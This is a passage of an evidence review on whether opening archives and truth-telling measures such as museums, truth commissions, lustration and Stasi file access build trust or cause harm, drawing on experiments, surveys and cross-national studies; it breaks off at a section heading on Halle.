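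In *Do transitional justice museums persuade visitors?*, Balcells, Palanza and Voytas (2020) randomly assigned 502 university students in Santiago either to spend an hour at a transitional justice museum with an audio guide or to fill in a survey in a computer lab. None of the students had been to the museum before, and they did not know their assignment in advance. Just over half turned up, 143 for the museum and 126 for the lab.

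The visit changed some opinions modestly. Satisfaction with democracy rose by 0.14 on a four-point scale, support for a hypothetical military government fell by 11%, and support for compensating victims rose. Right-leaning students complained that the museum was biased, but their support for military government still fell by 17%. Visitors left feeling more frightened, disgusted, hostile and inspired than the students in the lab.

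Despite those emotions, visitors became more willing to pardon the perpetrators, especially those on the left. This suggests that detailed evidence of atrocities does not automatically make people vengeful. But these students were too young to have lived under the dictatorship, and the museum did not tell them which of their neighbours had worked for the secret police.

Only 18 of the visitors (13%) said the information was new to them, so the presentation probably affected them more than the facts did. Trust in the Church also rose. The museum gives a good deal of space to a Catholic organisation that helped victims. A different selection of equally genuine documents could presumably have had a different effect, so whoever explains a collection has some power over what people conclude from it.

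It is less clear how long the changes last. After a week, most were still in the same direction, but several, including the one on pardons, could have been due to chance. Only 131 students answered the last survey, six months later.

The same approach had less effect in Northern Ireland, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Do Transitional Justice Museums Change Minds?* (2026), a report on a talk by Balcells. An exhibition in Belfast about the Troubles, the conflict between mostly Protestant unionists and mostly Catholic nationalists, moved visitors but barely changed what they thought of the other side. Visitors to the Holocaust museum in Washington did become more supportive of democracy and more sympathetic to Jewish people, with some effects lasting at least a month. Balcells calls it a paradox that the societies that most need such museums are less likely to build them and benefit least when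 they do.

### Reports and broadcasts

Norway offers the closest thing to a test of a published document's effects. On 1 June 2023, a commission there released its report on the state's long effort to make the Sámi, an indigenous people, and other minorities give up their languages and cultures. Binningsbø, Dyrstad and Finseraas (2025), in *How Does Public Opinion Respond to Government Injustices Against Historically Discriminated Minorities?*, surveyed 1,552 people from the majority population in the two weeks before the release and another 1,410 in the two weeks after. Many in the second group had heard about the report from the news, which focused on children taken from Sámi families and mistreated at boarding schools.

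Support for the idea that truth commissions improve relations rose from 0.56 to about 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Prejudice did not change, and neither did support for minority rights or willingness to vote for a party that defended them. The gain came mainly from municipalities where few members of the minorities live. Where they do live, people were already arguing about land rights, and the day after the report's release protesters blocked the entrances to ministries over a wind farm on Sámi grazing land. The report seems to have influenced people who had no firm view yet. Two weeks is a short time, and the survey left out the minorities themselves, so it can't show what the report meant to them.

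South Africa's hearings reached the whole country through live broadcasts. *Building States Through Public Truth-Telling* (Gautier, Horta-Saenz and Russo, 2024) compares suburbs that differed, largely by chance, in how much of this coverage they received. Greater exposure brought Black South Africans closer together but weakened relations between races and increased segregation. This is some of the best evidence that disclosure can set groups against each other.

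*Nation building in post-conflict settings* (2023), published a year earlier, compared municipalities and found much more favorable results for the same broadcasts. Where more of the hearings had reached people, there is less violence today and more trust in the institutions created after apartheid. The two results can both be right, since people can live further apart and still fight less. Citing only one would give a misleading picture of what the hearings did.

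Colombia would have been a natural place for a larger test, but no experiment on the effects of its truth commission's final report seems to have appeared. WOLA's *Colombia’s Truth Commission Final Report* (2022) explains that the commission, which presented its report on 28 June 2022, had a mandate to identify the groups that took part in the armed conflict rather than determine individual guilt. One difficulty is that only 30% of respondents in *Public Perceptions of the Transitional Justice Components of the 2016 Colombian Peace* (Cárdenas, Downing and colleagues, 2022) had heard about the commission's work.

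Two Colombian video experiments suggest that the choice of material matters. The Loop's *Apologies, forgiveness, and the peace-agreement divide in Colombia* reports on one in Meta, a region the war hit hard. Researchers showed a random group of residents an apology by a former leader of the FARC, the country's largest guerrilla force, but on average it did not make them more willing to accept ex-fighters back. *Exposure to a Media Intervention Helps Promote Peace in Colombia* (Bruneau, Casas and colleagues, 2022) reports more success with a video that humanised ordinary ex-fighters. Viewers came to believe that ex-fighters could change, supported reintegration more and gave more to organisations that help them, and the effects lasted at least three months. Neither video included information about who had harmed the viewers' own families.

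### Why a forum is a poor stand-in for a database

The strongest of these studies, from Sierra Leone, is also the one least like an online archive, because victims and perpetrators agreed to take part and the community had months to prepare. People named in a database usually have not given their consent, and they may learn about the release from a stranger who has already found them in it.

Truth-telling forums and secret police files also differ in what they reveal. Because so much of the violence in Sierra Leone was between people who knew each other, a confession often made public what the village already knew or suspected. A secret police file can reveal something that nobody suspected, for example that a trusted friend was an informer. The forums therefore provide evidence about whether people can forgive a known enemy, but very little about what happens when they discover a new one.

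I think opening an archive may reproduce the psychological harms of truth-telling more easily than its social gains, because reading a file can bring back memories without anyone asking for forgiveness.

That is an inference, and whether it holds depends on who is reading. A file can revive a survivor's memories, but a great-grandchild has none to revive and may react more like the students in Santiago. A reader at home can also stop reading, unlike a witness in front of the whole village.

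An archive could test directly how reading a file affects people and whether support makes a difference. When more people ask for their files than the staff can serve at once, the archive could choose at random who gets theirs first, and separately choose at random who is offered a conversation with a counsellor. It could then compare the groups a few months later.

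## Surveys of people who learned about the past

Until an archive runs a test like that, most evidence on how whole populations respond to disclosure comes from surveys. These reach far more people than village experiments do, including people who never attended a hearing or visited an archive. But most surveys question people only once, after the disclosure, so they can't show what the same people thought before it.

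### Believing the commission in South Africa

South Africa's truth commission was based on the idea that knowing the past would make people more tolerant and reconciled. Gibson (2004) tested this in *Does Truth Lead to Reconciliation* by surveying more than 3,700 South Africans two to three years after the commission's main report. According to his *Survey of Truth and Reconciliation in South Africa, 2000-2001* (2005), the sample included at least 250 people from most of the major racial, ethnic and language groups, so he could compare groups as well as calculate national averages.

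Gibson, a political scientist, treated reconciliation as a set of attitudes: rejecting racial prejudice, tolerating political opponents, supporting human rights and accepting the new political institutions. He used "truth" to mean the commission's version of the past. He explains in *The Contributions of Truth to Reconciliation* (2006) that he measured how far ordinary people believed this version, without judging whether it was accurate.

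Nearly half of South Africans were at least somewhat reconciled, according to Hagan and Kutnjak Ivković's (2006) review of Gibson's book *Overcoming Apartheid*. The share was 59% among Coloured people (the South African term for a group of mostly mixed ancestry), 56% among whites and about a third among Black South Africans. It also differed by language, with 75% of English-speaking Coloured people and 17% of Black Sotho speakers at least somewhat reconciled.

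The racial groups differed much less in how much of the commission's account they accepted, and people who accepted more of it were more reconciled. But this link was over twice as strong among white South Africans as among Black South Africans (0.53 against 0.23 in Gibson's statistical model).

The link does not show which came first. A white man who already has Black friends may find the commission's findings easier to accept than one who is afraid of his Black neighbours. In that case, reconciliation would lead to belief in the commission. Gibson tried to address this problem with instrumental variables. The method requires a factor that affects whether people accept the commission's account but does not otherwise affect how reconciled they are. The researcher then uses only the differences in acceptance that this factor predicts. Gibson's results supported the view that accepting the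 account led to reconciliation, but they depend on the chosen factor having no other influence. He acknowledged that following the same people over time would have been more convincing.

His answer to whether truth reconciled the country was "a cautious and qualified 'yes'". He thought truth may have caused reconciliation among white, Coloured and Asian-origin South Africans, and he found no group in which it had undermined reconciliation. He did not claim that it caused reconciliation among Black South Africans, who were the majority and apartheid's main victims. The press release for his book *Overcoming Apartheid* (2004), from Washington University in St. Louis, was much less careful and cited "hard evidence" that faith in truth explained the country's success.

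Gibson attributes the link to shared blame. The commission concluded that both sides in the struggle had done horrible things. He argues that people who accept this stop seeing the struggle as one between absolute good and infinite evil, and can take the other side's complaints more seriously. The files of a single secret police force might not have that effect, because its officers never set out to investigate both sides fairly.

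Gibson's results are also compatible with Gautier and colleagues' finding that broadcasts of the hearings weakened relations between races. Gibson measured belief, whereas Gautier and colleagues measured exposure, and someone can watch every broadcast and still reject what the witnesses say. An archive that puts its records online controls only exposure.

People could believe in the commission without approving of everything it did. It granted amnesty to about 850 people, and in an experiment within the survey, most respondents judged amnesty unfair. Gibson tested whether a perpetrator's remorse or shame could make up for the lack of punishment. Hagan and Kutnjak Ivković were not convinced that this tested retribution, because most victims would consider remorse too little and too late.

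In 2021, 58% of 2,374 South African respondents agreed that the Truth and Reconciliation Commission had provided a good foundation for reconciliation and 15% disagreed, according to unweighted counts in DataFirst's *Q35. Statements about reconciliation*. But in the 2025 round of the same survey, 73% strongly agreed that the country still needed reconciliation, and only just over half thought it had made progress, according to Cape Times' *Public confidence in South Africa's GNU remains low, says 2025 Reconciliation Barometer* (2025). The main barriers were poverty and unequal incomes, which opening archives cannot fix. The Institute for Justice and Reconciliation, which runs the survey, also warned of a gap in knowledge of the past between younger and older South Africans, which it called "a potential rupture in the collective memory" (IJR, 2025).

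### Dismissal, exposure and confession in Central Europe

A survey can provide better evidence of cause and effect if it includes an experiment. *Lustration systems and trust* (Choi and David, 2012) reports an experiment included in national surveys in the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland. *Lustration and Transitional Justice* (David, 2011) describes the 2007 experiment in detail.

Interviewers told about 3,000 people a story about a "Mr Novak" (the surname was different in Poland and Hungary). Under communism, Novak had been an expert in an enterprise and had secretly reported on his colleagues. He had recently taken a job in a government ministry. Each respondent heard a randomly chosen version of what happened next. The ministry either dismissed Novak or kept him on, he either confessed to his past or denied it, and the details of his past, including his cover name, either became public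 or did not. The order of events also varied, which made sixteen versions in total.

Respondents then answered four questions about whether they trusted the ministry in general and whether they expected it to be efficient, obey the law and be loyal to democracy. Together the answers gave a trust score from 0 to 16, which averaged about 7. The table shows how much each ending changed the score. "n.s." marks differences that are not statistically significant.

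| Ending | All three countries | Czech Republic | Hungary | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal rather than staying on | +2.87 | +3.83 | +3.02 | +1.81 |
| Confession rather than denial | +0.95 | +1.17 | +1.05 | +0.57 (n.s.) |
| Publication of details rather than none | +0.29 (n.s.) | +0.64 (n.s.) | +0.13 (n.s.) | +0.17 (n.s.) |

Dismissal was by far the most effective, even in Hungary, where the real lustration system exposed officials but almost never removed them. David had worried that dismissal would please only opponents of the old regime, but its effect stayed about as large after he adjusted for how harshly each respondent judged Novak.

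Every respondent already knew that Novak had been an informer, because the story began with it. To test exposure, the versions differed in whether the public got further embarrassing details, such as his cover name. Choi and David found that this shaming reduced trust in the official himself and added little or nothing to trust in the ministry. Their experiment did not test how people respond when they first learn that an official was an informer, which is what happens when someone opens an archive.

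Confession was more effective than exposure, although both made the facts public. David concludes that people are willing to give someone a second chance if they show a change of heart. In Poland, a confession was more effective if the details had not already come out, so the timing of a release matters. If an archive publishes millions of names on one day, nobody on the list can come forward first, and a later admission may look forced.

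The interviewers also asked people why they thought Novak had informed, since the story did not say. Those who thought he had acted out of self-interest trusted the ministry less than those who thought he had believed in communism. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that readers given just a name will assume a motive and judge the person by it.

Between 17% and 21% of respondents answered incorrectly when asked whether Novak had been dismissed, had been exposed or had confessed. Such mistakes usually make effects look smaller, so confusion probably doesn't explain the effect of dismissal. A bigger problem is that respondents heard about a stranger and answered within minutes. They might have felt differently about a popular local official, or about the same ministry a year later.

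### Lustration and trust between people

In *Building Trust and Democracy* (2017), the political scientist Cynthia Horne compared real programmes in twelve post-communist countries between 1989 and 2012. Broad, compulsory programmes had the largest effects, limited or voluntary ones had smaller effects, and largely symbolic measures had the smallest. The programmes supported some kinds of political trust but undermined some aspects of trust between people.

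The effect of lustration is hard to isolate with only twelve countries. A government that can enforce a strict law may also collect taxes fairly and run decent courts, and people may trust it for those reasons. The Novak experiment does not have this problem, and it also found that removing people from office raised political trust the most. This agreement makes both results more believable. Neither result gives much support to the idea that publishing names alone is enough.

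The evidence on trust between people is weaker. In a later essay, *Lustration of Informers to Promote Trust* (2024), Horne calls the effect unclear and notes that some studies found little or no change.

Horne thinks reactions were muted partly because informers were so varied. Some wanted to protect their families or avoid punishment, while others wanted money, believed in communism or had a grudge. People who learned about them felt anger and sadness, but also forgiveness and even empathy. Many informers did not feel obliged to leave public life, and voters kept electing some of them. Even Lech Wałęsa, who led the opposition in Poland and became president in 1990, had an informer file.

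National averages also hide rare but severe cases. A woman who discovers that her brother reported on her may never trust anyone in the same way again, but her survey answers will barely change her country's average.

### Why East Germans left their files unread

Many East Germans decided not to risk what they might discover in their Stasi files. This is deliberate ignorance, which means choosing not to learn something that would be easy to find out. *Why people choose deliberate ignorance in times of societal transformation* (Hertwig and Ellerbrock, 2022) studied people who had never applied for their file.

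To estimate how common this was, they used a representative survey of 2,317 people who had lived in East Germany and were at least 25 when the Berlin Wall fell. Of these, 42% thought there might be a file on them, and about as many did not know. Only 28% of those who thought there might be one had applied to see it.

Scaled up to the adult population, the survey result implies that about 5.25 million people thought they might have a file. By the end of 2020 the archive had received 2.17 million first applications, about 408,000 of them from West Germany. That leaves roughly 1.76 million from the East, or about a third of 5.25 million, reasonably close to the survey's 28%. The estimate is rough, but it is fairly safe to say that most people who suspected they had a file never asked for it. When people did apply, the archive found no documents in about two-fifths of cases.

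To find out why, Hertwig and Ellerbrock appealed for volunteers on the radio and in newspapers. The 161 people who came forward all believed that the Stasi had kept a file on them, but none had applied to see it. Five took part in pilot interviews, and another 22 gave interviews that averaged about two hours. The other 134, whose median age was 65, answered a questionnaire that listed 15 possible reasons and let them choose as many as they liked. These were the most common reasons.

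| Reason for not reading the file | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| The information is no longer relevant | 78.4% |
| A colleague may have been an informer | 58.2% |
| A friend or relative may have been an informer | 54.5% |
| It could damage my ability to trust | 44.0% |
| The paperwork | 40.3% |
| I already know what is in it | 38.8% |
| It is wrong to see East Germany only in terms of the Stasi | 38.1% |
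| It could make me doubt my judgement of character | 30.6% |
| The information is not accurate | 29.1% |
| I want to avoid difficult decisions | 27.6% |

The most common answer, that the file was irrelevant, is also the least informative. Of the 105 people who gave it, only one gave no other reason, and 73 also feared that someone close to them had been an informer. One man used the words "relevance" or "relevant" 21 times in his interview, but also said that such knowledge could haunt a person for life and destroy friendships. He seems to have meant only that the file could not change the past.

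Paperwork could also be an excuse for not applying. Another man had filled in the application more than once without sending it, because he did not want to read that his former partner had betrayed him. The interviewees thought almost entirely about what they might lose, and none considered that the file might clear the person they suspected.

Others refused on principle to read their files. One said that the file was his and he would not "beg" the new German state to see it. The novelist Günter Grass, a West German, had a Stasi file of more than 1,200 pages. History News Network's *Former East Germans Largely Eschewed Opportunity to Read their Stasi Files* reports that he called such records "like a poison" because readers took them as valid documents, even though he thought large parts were exaggerated or invented.

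The percentages describe 134 people who cared enough about not reading their file to contact researchers, so the sample probably leaves out people who simply never got round to applying. Hertwig and Ellerbrock acknowledge that people may also misremember or rationalize their motives. None of the 22 interviewees reported severe abuse such as imprisonment, and Hertwig and Ellerbrock suggest that people who had suffered it may feel a much stronger need to know who was responsible.

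Some victims want the evidence. Stefan Trobisch-Lütge, a psychologist who treats people the Stasi spied on, told *National Geographic* that for some of them the file proves "that really all did happen", while others find it terrifying (Schultheis, 2021, *As Germany's secret-police archive shutters, reckoning for its victims continues*).

### When someone else can search

People who don't read their own file avoid learning what it says only as long as nobody else reads it and tells them. Few others could read it under the German system, because access was typically limited to the person and close relatives, Schultheis reports.

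Even so, the protection was never complete. One of Hertwig and Ellerbrock's interviewees had a daughter who had read her own Stasi file. The mother had good reason to think the file mentioned her, because she and her husband had been told to break off contact with their daughter over a foreign boyfriend. When the daughter brought up the file, the mother did not ask about it, and she could stay ignorant only because her daughter let the subject drop.

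A search engine would make this kind of ignorance much harder to maintain. A cousin, neighbour or journalist could search for a name out of curiosity, then mention the result at a family dinner or print it in a newspaper. This is an inference, since Hertwig and Ellerbrock did not study online search.

The more people can search an archive, the more likely it is that at least one will look someone up and tell them what they found, even if each searcher is unlikely to do so. Suppose each person with access has a 2% chance of doing this, independently of the others. If five close relatives have access, the chance that at least one does it is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. If fifty relatives, neighbours and colleagues have access, it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The 2% is invented, and real people influence one another.

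People who are told by someone else also lose control over when they find out. Hertwig and Ellerbrock found that the decision not to read one's file was not always final. An 80-year-old man reconsidered after hearing a woman of his generation describe reading hers. The researchers suggest that someone might also change their mind once a relative they suspected had died. People can wait for such a moment if their file is unread, but not if a neighbour has already told them the name.

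A search engine would help some people. It would remove the paperwork that 40% of the volunteers mentioned, and a few searchers would learn that they had wrongly suspected a friend for thirty years. A relative's file can also bring good news. Tilmann Löser, who was six when the Wall fell, read his mother's file and found mostly letters to fellow chemists in West Germany. He told Schultheis that it helped the family talk about a period that his parents had been nervous to discuss. But nobody can know before opening a file whether it will be as thin and harmless as this one.

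### People whom surveys miss

The people with the most to lose from the release of files hardly appear in national surveys. If one East German in a hundred was an informer, a sample of 1,000 would include about ten. That is too few to analyse, and some of them would not admit it.

Refusal to take part is a further problem. In Poland, only 26% of the people selected for the survey containing the Novak story completed it, compared with 60% in Hungary. Random assignment still makes the comparison between endings fair among those who answered, but it can't show how the others would have reacted. People who avoid their own files may well also avoid an interviewer who wants to talk about informers.

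Surveys also can't settle how to weigh one person's wish to know against another's wish not to. Even if 70% of a country's people wanted an archive online and felt better once it was there, that would not show whether their gain justified telling a woman in the other 30% that her sister had informed on her.

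## Comparisons across countries and regions

Supporters hope that a truth commission will make a country less likely to return to police torture or civil war. Political scientists test this by comparing dozens of countries over several decades. Their results often disagree, and they provide much more evidence about commissions than about archives.

### Why a raw comparison misleads

Governments don't decide at random whether to set up a truth commission, so comparing countries with and without one can be misleading. Suppose 200 countries have just removed a dictator, and commissions have no effect on violence. In 100 of these countries the old army has lost its power, and 10% will see new violence. In the other 100 the army is still strong, and 50% will see new violence. If 80 countries with a weak army and 20 with a strong one set up a commission, violence will return in 18 of the 100 countries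 with a commission (8 with a weak army and 10 with a strong one) and in 42 of the 100 without one. The commissions will seem to have prevented more than half of the violence.

Now suppose that most of the calm countries put their old rulers on trial instead, while most of the tense ones find trials too dangerous and settle for a commission. If the commission group has 80 tense countries and 20 calm ones, the two totals swap, and commissions that have no effect on violence seem to have more than doubled it.

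*Truth commissions, trials*, an analysis of about 30 transitions, mainly in Latin America and Africa, found that a government's choice of measures depended largely on the relative strength of the public's demand for justice and the old regime's demand for impunity. Trials became more likely as the old regime got weaker. Esala and Peters (2026), in *Accountability for Atrocities*, warn that countries that adopt such measures may already be more committed to peace. Researchers adjust for the differences they can measure, but a new government's fear of its own generals is hard to quantify.

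Coppock and Kaur (2022), in *Qualitative Imputation of Missing Potential Outcomes*, distrusted these adjustments and took a different approach. They listed 63 transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2008. In only eight cases, the country set up a truth commission within about three years and saw it through to a final report. Authoritarian rule returned within ten years in one of those eight cases (12.5%) and in nine of the other 55 (16.4%). One more return to authoritarian rule among the eight would have made their rate the higher of the two.

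They then read the history of each case and judged, where they could, what would have happened if the government had made the opposite choice. They estimated an 80% chance that South Africa would have returned to authoritarian rule without its commission. Uruguay had no commission when military rule ended, and they estimated a 90% chance that creating one would have brought authoritarian rule back. In 32 cases they knew too little to judge, so they worked out the best and worst possibilities.

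On this basis, a commission changes the chance of a return to authoritarian rule by between −2 and +49 percentage points. The range extends so far towards harm mainly because democracy survived in most of the cases without a commission. In the surviving democracies where a commission's likely effect could not be judged, it could only have made no difference or made the outcome worse. The same method, applied to 54 endings of civil wars, six of them with commissions, gives a range of −3 to +42 points for the chance of renewed violence.

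For the eight cases with commissions, the judgements imply that the risk fell by 22.5 points. The article printed 15, but *Errata*, a later list of corrections, explains that the data file had the wrong probability for South Africa. The 80% for South Africa contributes 10 of the 22.5 points in the eight-case average, so almost half of the corrected figure depends on one opinion about one country. But if the judgements are roughly right, commissions helped where governments chose them and would have been dangerous in some places where governments did not, so an average over all countries would not describe either group.

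### Commissions alone and in combination

In the best-known comparison, the effect of a truth commission depends on what else a country does. Olsen, Payne and Reiter (2009), in *Does Transitional Justice Work?*, studied 91 transitions from authoritarian rule between 1970 and 2004. They measured democracy with Freedom House ratings and human rights with the Political Terror Scale, which grades state violence on five levels using reports from Amnesty International and the US State Department.

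Countries that had only a truth commission did worse on these measures, and the difference was statistically significant. Trials alone and amnesties alone made no detectable difference. Scores improved where countries combined trials with amnesties, with or without a truth commission. *The Justice Balance* (2010) reports the same finding.

Olsen and colleagues explain that an amnesty reassures the people who could overthrow the new government, while trials show that crimes have consequences. The trials can come years later, once the government is secure. In Latin America, eight of 19 transitions included trials, and seven of those also had amnesties.

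The negative result for commissions alone is consistent with what we would expect from the example of the tense countries. A government may set up only a commission because its army forbids trials, and its human rights record may be poor for the same reason. The safeguards that Olsen and colleagues describe for this analysis, such as adjusting for region, would not remove this problem. Their result also gives no clear reason for a government that already has trials and amnesties to add a commission.

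Eric Wiebelhaus-Brahm, a political scientist, combined statistics with case studies of individual commissions. The case studies found some evidence that commissions can improve human rights and, in some circumstances, democracy. He treated his cross-national statistics as a first step towards testing whether this holds generally. In a passage that Coppock and Kaur quote, he suggests that if South Africa had not had its commission, a blanket amnesty would probably have led to vigilante attacks, and trials of apartheid officials might have led to civil war. This explains how a commission could have kept the peace, which a regression cannot do. However, nobody can check what would have happened without the commission.

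In *Accountability by Numbers*, Bates, Cinar and Nalepa (2020) argue that earlier datasets failed partly because they recorded only whether a country had a measure, or the year it began. For example, a dataset with a single yes-or-no column would count Nigeria's truth commission like any other. The president appointed it soon after the transition of 1999, and it reported in 2002, but the Supreme Court then ruled its mandate unconstitutional and the government decided not to publish the report.

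Bates and colleagues' dataset covers 84 countries from 1946 to 2016. It counts every step forward, such as a new law or a published report, and every step back. A country's "severity" score is the number of steps forward divided by the total number of steps plus one. Bates and colleagues used these scores to predict how far political power depends on wealth, as rated by experts for the Varieties of Democracy project. They chose this outcome because old elites often use their money to hold on to power.

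The table shows the estimated change in that rating when severity rises from 0 to 1. Positive numbers mean power depends less on wealth. The 95% ranges follow from the published standard errors.

| Measure | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Truth commissions | +0.12 | −0.37 to +0.60 |
| Purges of whole institutions | +0.54 | −0.12 to +1.20 |
| Vetting, all kinds | +0.67 | +0.16 to +1.17 |
| Vetting of secret collaborators | +0.61 | +0.14 to +1.07 |
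| Vetting of known collaborators | +0.18 | −0.29 to +0.65 |

The estimate for truth commissions is close to zero, but its range includes an effect as large as that of vetting secret collaborators, so it does not show that commissions do nothing. The outcome measure also favours vetting, as Bates and colleagues admit, because both concern elites.

The row on secret collaborators is the most relevant of these statistics to opened archives, because the category includes opening secret police files to identify informers. But it also includes laws that ban informers from office, so the row doesn't show the effect of opening the files alone. The score also counts political steps rather than their consequences. Spain gets 0.5 for vetting, not far below Hungary's 0.68, although its process began only in 2013, with a proposal in parliament to declassify military reports from the Franco era. And if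 Nalepa's theory is right, parties with informers in their own ranks avoid vetting, so countries that vet may already have differed from those that don't.

The newest results come from the Transitional Justice Evaluation Tools (TJET) project, whose database covers more than 190 countries from 1970 to 2020. In OpenGlobalRights' *New trends in transitional justice*, the project's researchers report that truth commissions, trials and reparations all correlate with less violent repression in new or struggling democracies. In 99 countries affected by civil war, commissions did not seem to lower the chance that fighting would resume, whereas holding ten trials was associated with about a 25% lower probability of renewed fighting after ten years of peace. Researchers writing for the World Bank also found that commissions had no effect on renewed conflict within three or five years.

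In *Transitional justice and the problem of democratic decline*, Dancy and Thoms (2025) examined 118 periods of democracy in 89 countries between 1970 and 2023. Transitional justice as a whole was associated with stronger elections and courts. It may help to prevent a democracy from collapsing, but it did not stop elected governments from gradually restricting civic groups. Time alone could explain part of this pattern, because the democracies that broke down had lasted about 12 years on average, compared with 26 for those that did not decline, and so had less time to hold trials or finish a commission's work. TJET's *Is the global decline of democracy a failure of transitional justice?* (2025) cautions against treating the answers in the project's policy briefs as final.

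Studies may disagree partly because they count different things. *What is a Truth Commission and Why Does it Matter?* finds more than 70 bodies that might qualify as truth commissions and attributes inconsistent results to the lack of an agreed list. Esala and Peters reviewed 16 studies of renewed conflict. Only six covered truth commissions, and six of the 16 merged several measures into one variable. The evidence that commissions reduce repression is encouraging but weak, and there is no good evidence that they keep wars from restarting.

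### The harm done by spying

Regions of one country share most of their laws and history, so comparing them avoids some of these problems. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) studies the long-run effects of Stasi informers on East German counties. A raw comparison of these counties is still misleading. Lichter and colleagues note in the 2016 version that counties with more informers had more trust, because the Stasi did not spread its informers at random.

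Lichter and colleagues compared neighbouring counties on either side of East Germany's district borders. Almost all policy came from East Berlin, so these neighbours lived under the same economic and social policies. But each of the Stasi's district offices decided how to watch its own territory, so the neighbours could have very different numbers of informers. The district of Karl-Marx-Stadt, for example, had 11% of East Germany's population but around a third of all the people under constant surveillance. Lichter and colleagues used only the part of the difference in informer numbers that they could predict from how heavily each district spied in its other counties.

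An increase of one standard deviation in the density of informers, which is more than a third of the average density, had these effects after reunification:

| Outcome | Effect of more informers |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.1 standard deviations lower |
| Readiness to retaliate when treated badly | 0.18 standard deviations higher |
| Monthly income | 84 euros lower |
| Time spent unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |

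These results hold only if nothing else important changes at the district borders. That is plausible, since the districts could not make laws and the government drew their borders rather unsystematically in 1952. The effects were also larger where a border ran through an old province whose people shared a culture.

Lichter and colleagues measured the harm of being spied on, so these figures aren't evidence that opening the Stasi files damaged trust, though people could easily cite them that way. The study's comparison can't show whether opening the files reduced or worsened that harm, because East Germans on both sides of every district border gained access under the same national law.

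The estimates may mix the two effects. A county with more informers also had more people who could discover a betrayal once the files were open, so some of the lost trust may come from reading about the spying. Or the files may have cleared enough innocent friends to repair part of the damage, in which case the spying did more harm than the estimates suggest. Figures on how many people in each county asked for their file would help separate these possibilities, but Lichter and colleagues noted in 2016 that only annual national totals were available.

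### The missing data on opened archives

Dancy, Thoms and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing the Transitional Justice Evaluation Tools (TJET) database*, count TJET as the fifth major dataset that follows transitional justice over time. None of the five treats opening an archive as a separate measure. TJET classes declassifying secret files as vetting, along with dismissals and bans from office, and the dataset by Bates and colleagues does much the same. The other three have categories such as trials, amnesties, commissions and purges. These datasets therefore have no obvious place for a country that let millions of people read their files but dismissed nobody.

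A dataset that could show what opening an archive does would need at least the following.

| What to record | Why researchers need it |
|---|---|
| The date of each opening, closure or leak, and the places the records cover | To compare the same places before and after |
| Who could search, and whether on paper, on site or online | Reading one's own file may affect people differently from a public search |
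| How many people the records name, and which names staff removed | To tell the effect of the names from that of the history |
| Requests or searches by month and region | An archive that nobody reads can hardly change much |
| Archives that survived but stayed closed | To have something to compare the open ones with |
| Attacks on named people, lost jobs and suicides | To measure the harm to the people named |
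| Surveys of trust and mental health that began before the opening | To see what changed |

Governments that open their archives differ from those that don't, which makes comparisons between countries hard to interpret. Comparing districts within one country could avoid part of this problem. An archive that scans its records district by district could choose the order at random, and researchers could then compare districts whose records are already online with those whose records aren't yet. They would have to group people by the district in their records rather than by where they live now, since anyone can search an online archive from anywhere.

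## What followed when files were opened or lists leaked

In 1990 East Germany's last prime minister, Lothar de Maizière, predicted murder and manslaughter if the country opened the Stasi's files. The big datasets on transitional justice can't show whether such fears are reasonable, because they don't record attacks on people whose names become public. The evidence therefore comes from reports on single cases, which can be compared by how many names became public, how accurate they were, who controlled the release, and what harm to the people named was recorded.

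### Germany's reading rooms

The first damage came before anyone had a legal right to read a file. In March 1990 a political opponent accused the dissident Ralf Hirsch of Stasi connections. Hirsch managed, with great difficulty, to see his file, which the Stasi had stamped "very uncooperative". He later said he would have been finished without the file. Around the same time, records showed that Wolfgang Schnur, a leading candidate in the first free elections, had been an informer for many years. Danielson (2004), in *Privacy Rights and the Rights of Political Victims*, argues that such cases led East Germany's new parliament to favour opening the files. She also suspects that de Maizière's motives for his warning were mixed, since reports later linked him to the Stasi, though he denied having been an informer.

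People began reading their Stasi files in January 1992. By early 2020 the archive had counted 7.3 million requests of all kinds, more than 3 million of them from individuals, according to a chapter by its spokeswoman, Dagmar Hovestädt, in the collection edited by Boel and colleagues. There was no wave of killings. Danielson reports a few divorces and some suicides, but no mass retaliation against informers.

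Danielson gives no number for the suicides, and her information is third-hand. She relies on what the archive's staff told the British historian Timothy Garton Ash, who had read his own file and written a book about it. Archivists see how people react in the reading room but may never learn what happens after they go home. The staff also had reason to think well of the opening, as does Danielson, who calls it a success. Her account is good evidence against a bloodbath, but it can't rule out scattered assaults.

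One well-documented suicide is that of Gerhard Riege, a member of the German parliament for the successor to East Germany's ruling party, who killed himself in February 1992 after reports that he had informed for the Stasi in the 1950s. Kinzer (1992) reports in *The Long Arm of the Stasi* that the party had asked for background checks on all 13 of its members of parliament and gave a vote of confidence to the three who turned out to have worked for the Stasi. But rumours about Riege had long been circulating, other members had jeered at him during a session, and he wrote in his last note that he was afraid of the publicity. On this account, the trouble came from rumour, a background check and the press rather than from a victim who had read a file.

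Far more people also lost their jobs through background checks (lustration), which gave the information to employers, than through citizens reading their own files. Kinzer reports that thousands of judges, police officers, teachers and other public employees had lost their posts within weeks of the law taking effect. The archive handled about 1.5 million background checks in its first decade, roughly as many as the applications from citizens to see their own files.

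Exposure did not always end a career. The premier of Thuringia, Josef Duchac, lost office in January 1992 after his Stasi ties became public. But Manfred Stolpe, the premier of Brandenburg, another eastern state, stayed in office until 2002, although according to the files he had held hundreds of meetings with Stasi officers over 27 years. Stolpe had been a negotiator for the Protestant church, and many East Germans accepted his explanation that he had to talk to the Stasi to get anything done. Concealing a Stasi past could damage a career more than the past did. Matthews reports that as late as 2017 Berlin's housing secretary resigned under pressure because he had not told an earlier employer that he had once been a Stasi cadet.

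Uproar over the unmasking of real and alleged informers led the federal parliament to set up a 43-member commission of inquiry in March 1992, according to GHDI, an online collection of documents on German history. The commission's remit covered the whole East German dictatorship, not only the Stasi. Chancellor Helmut Kohl would have preferred to destroy the Stasi files, which he said gave off "a nauseous smell", according to The Independent's *Close files* (1993).

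The slow pace of the opening may explain some of the calm. In the state of Saxony-Anhalt, about 80,000 people applied in 1992 and usually waited five years (Raue and Reichert 2004). People therefore learned about betrayals one household at a time, often long after their first anger. *Darf man das?* ("Is that allowed?"), the booklet that gives these figures, is mainly about a city in the same state where the names came out all at once.

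### The list in Halle

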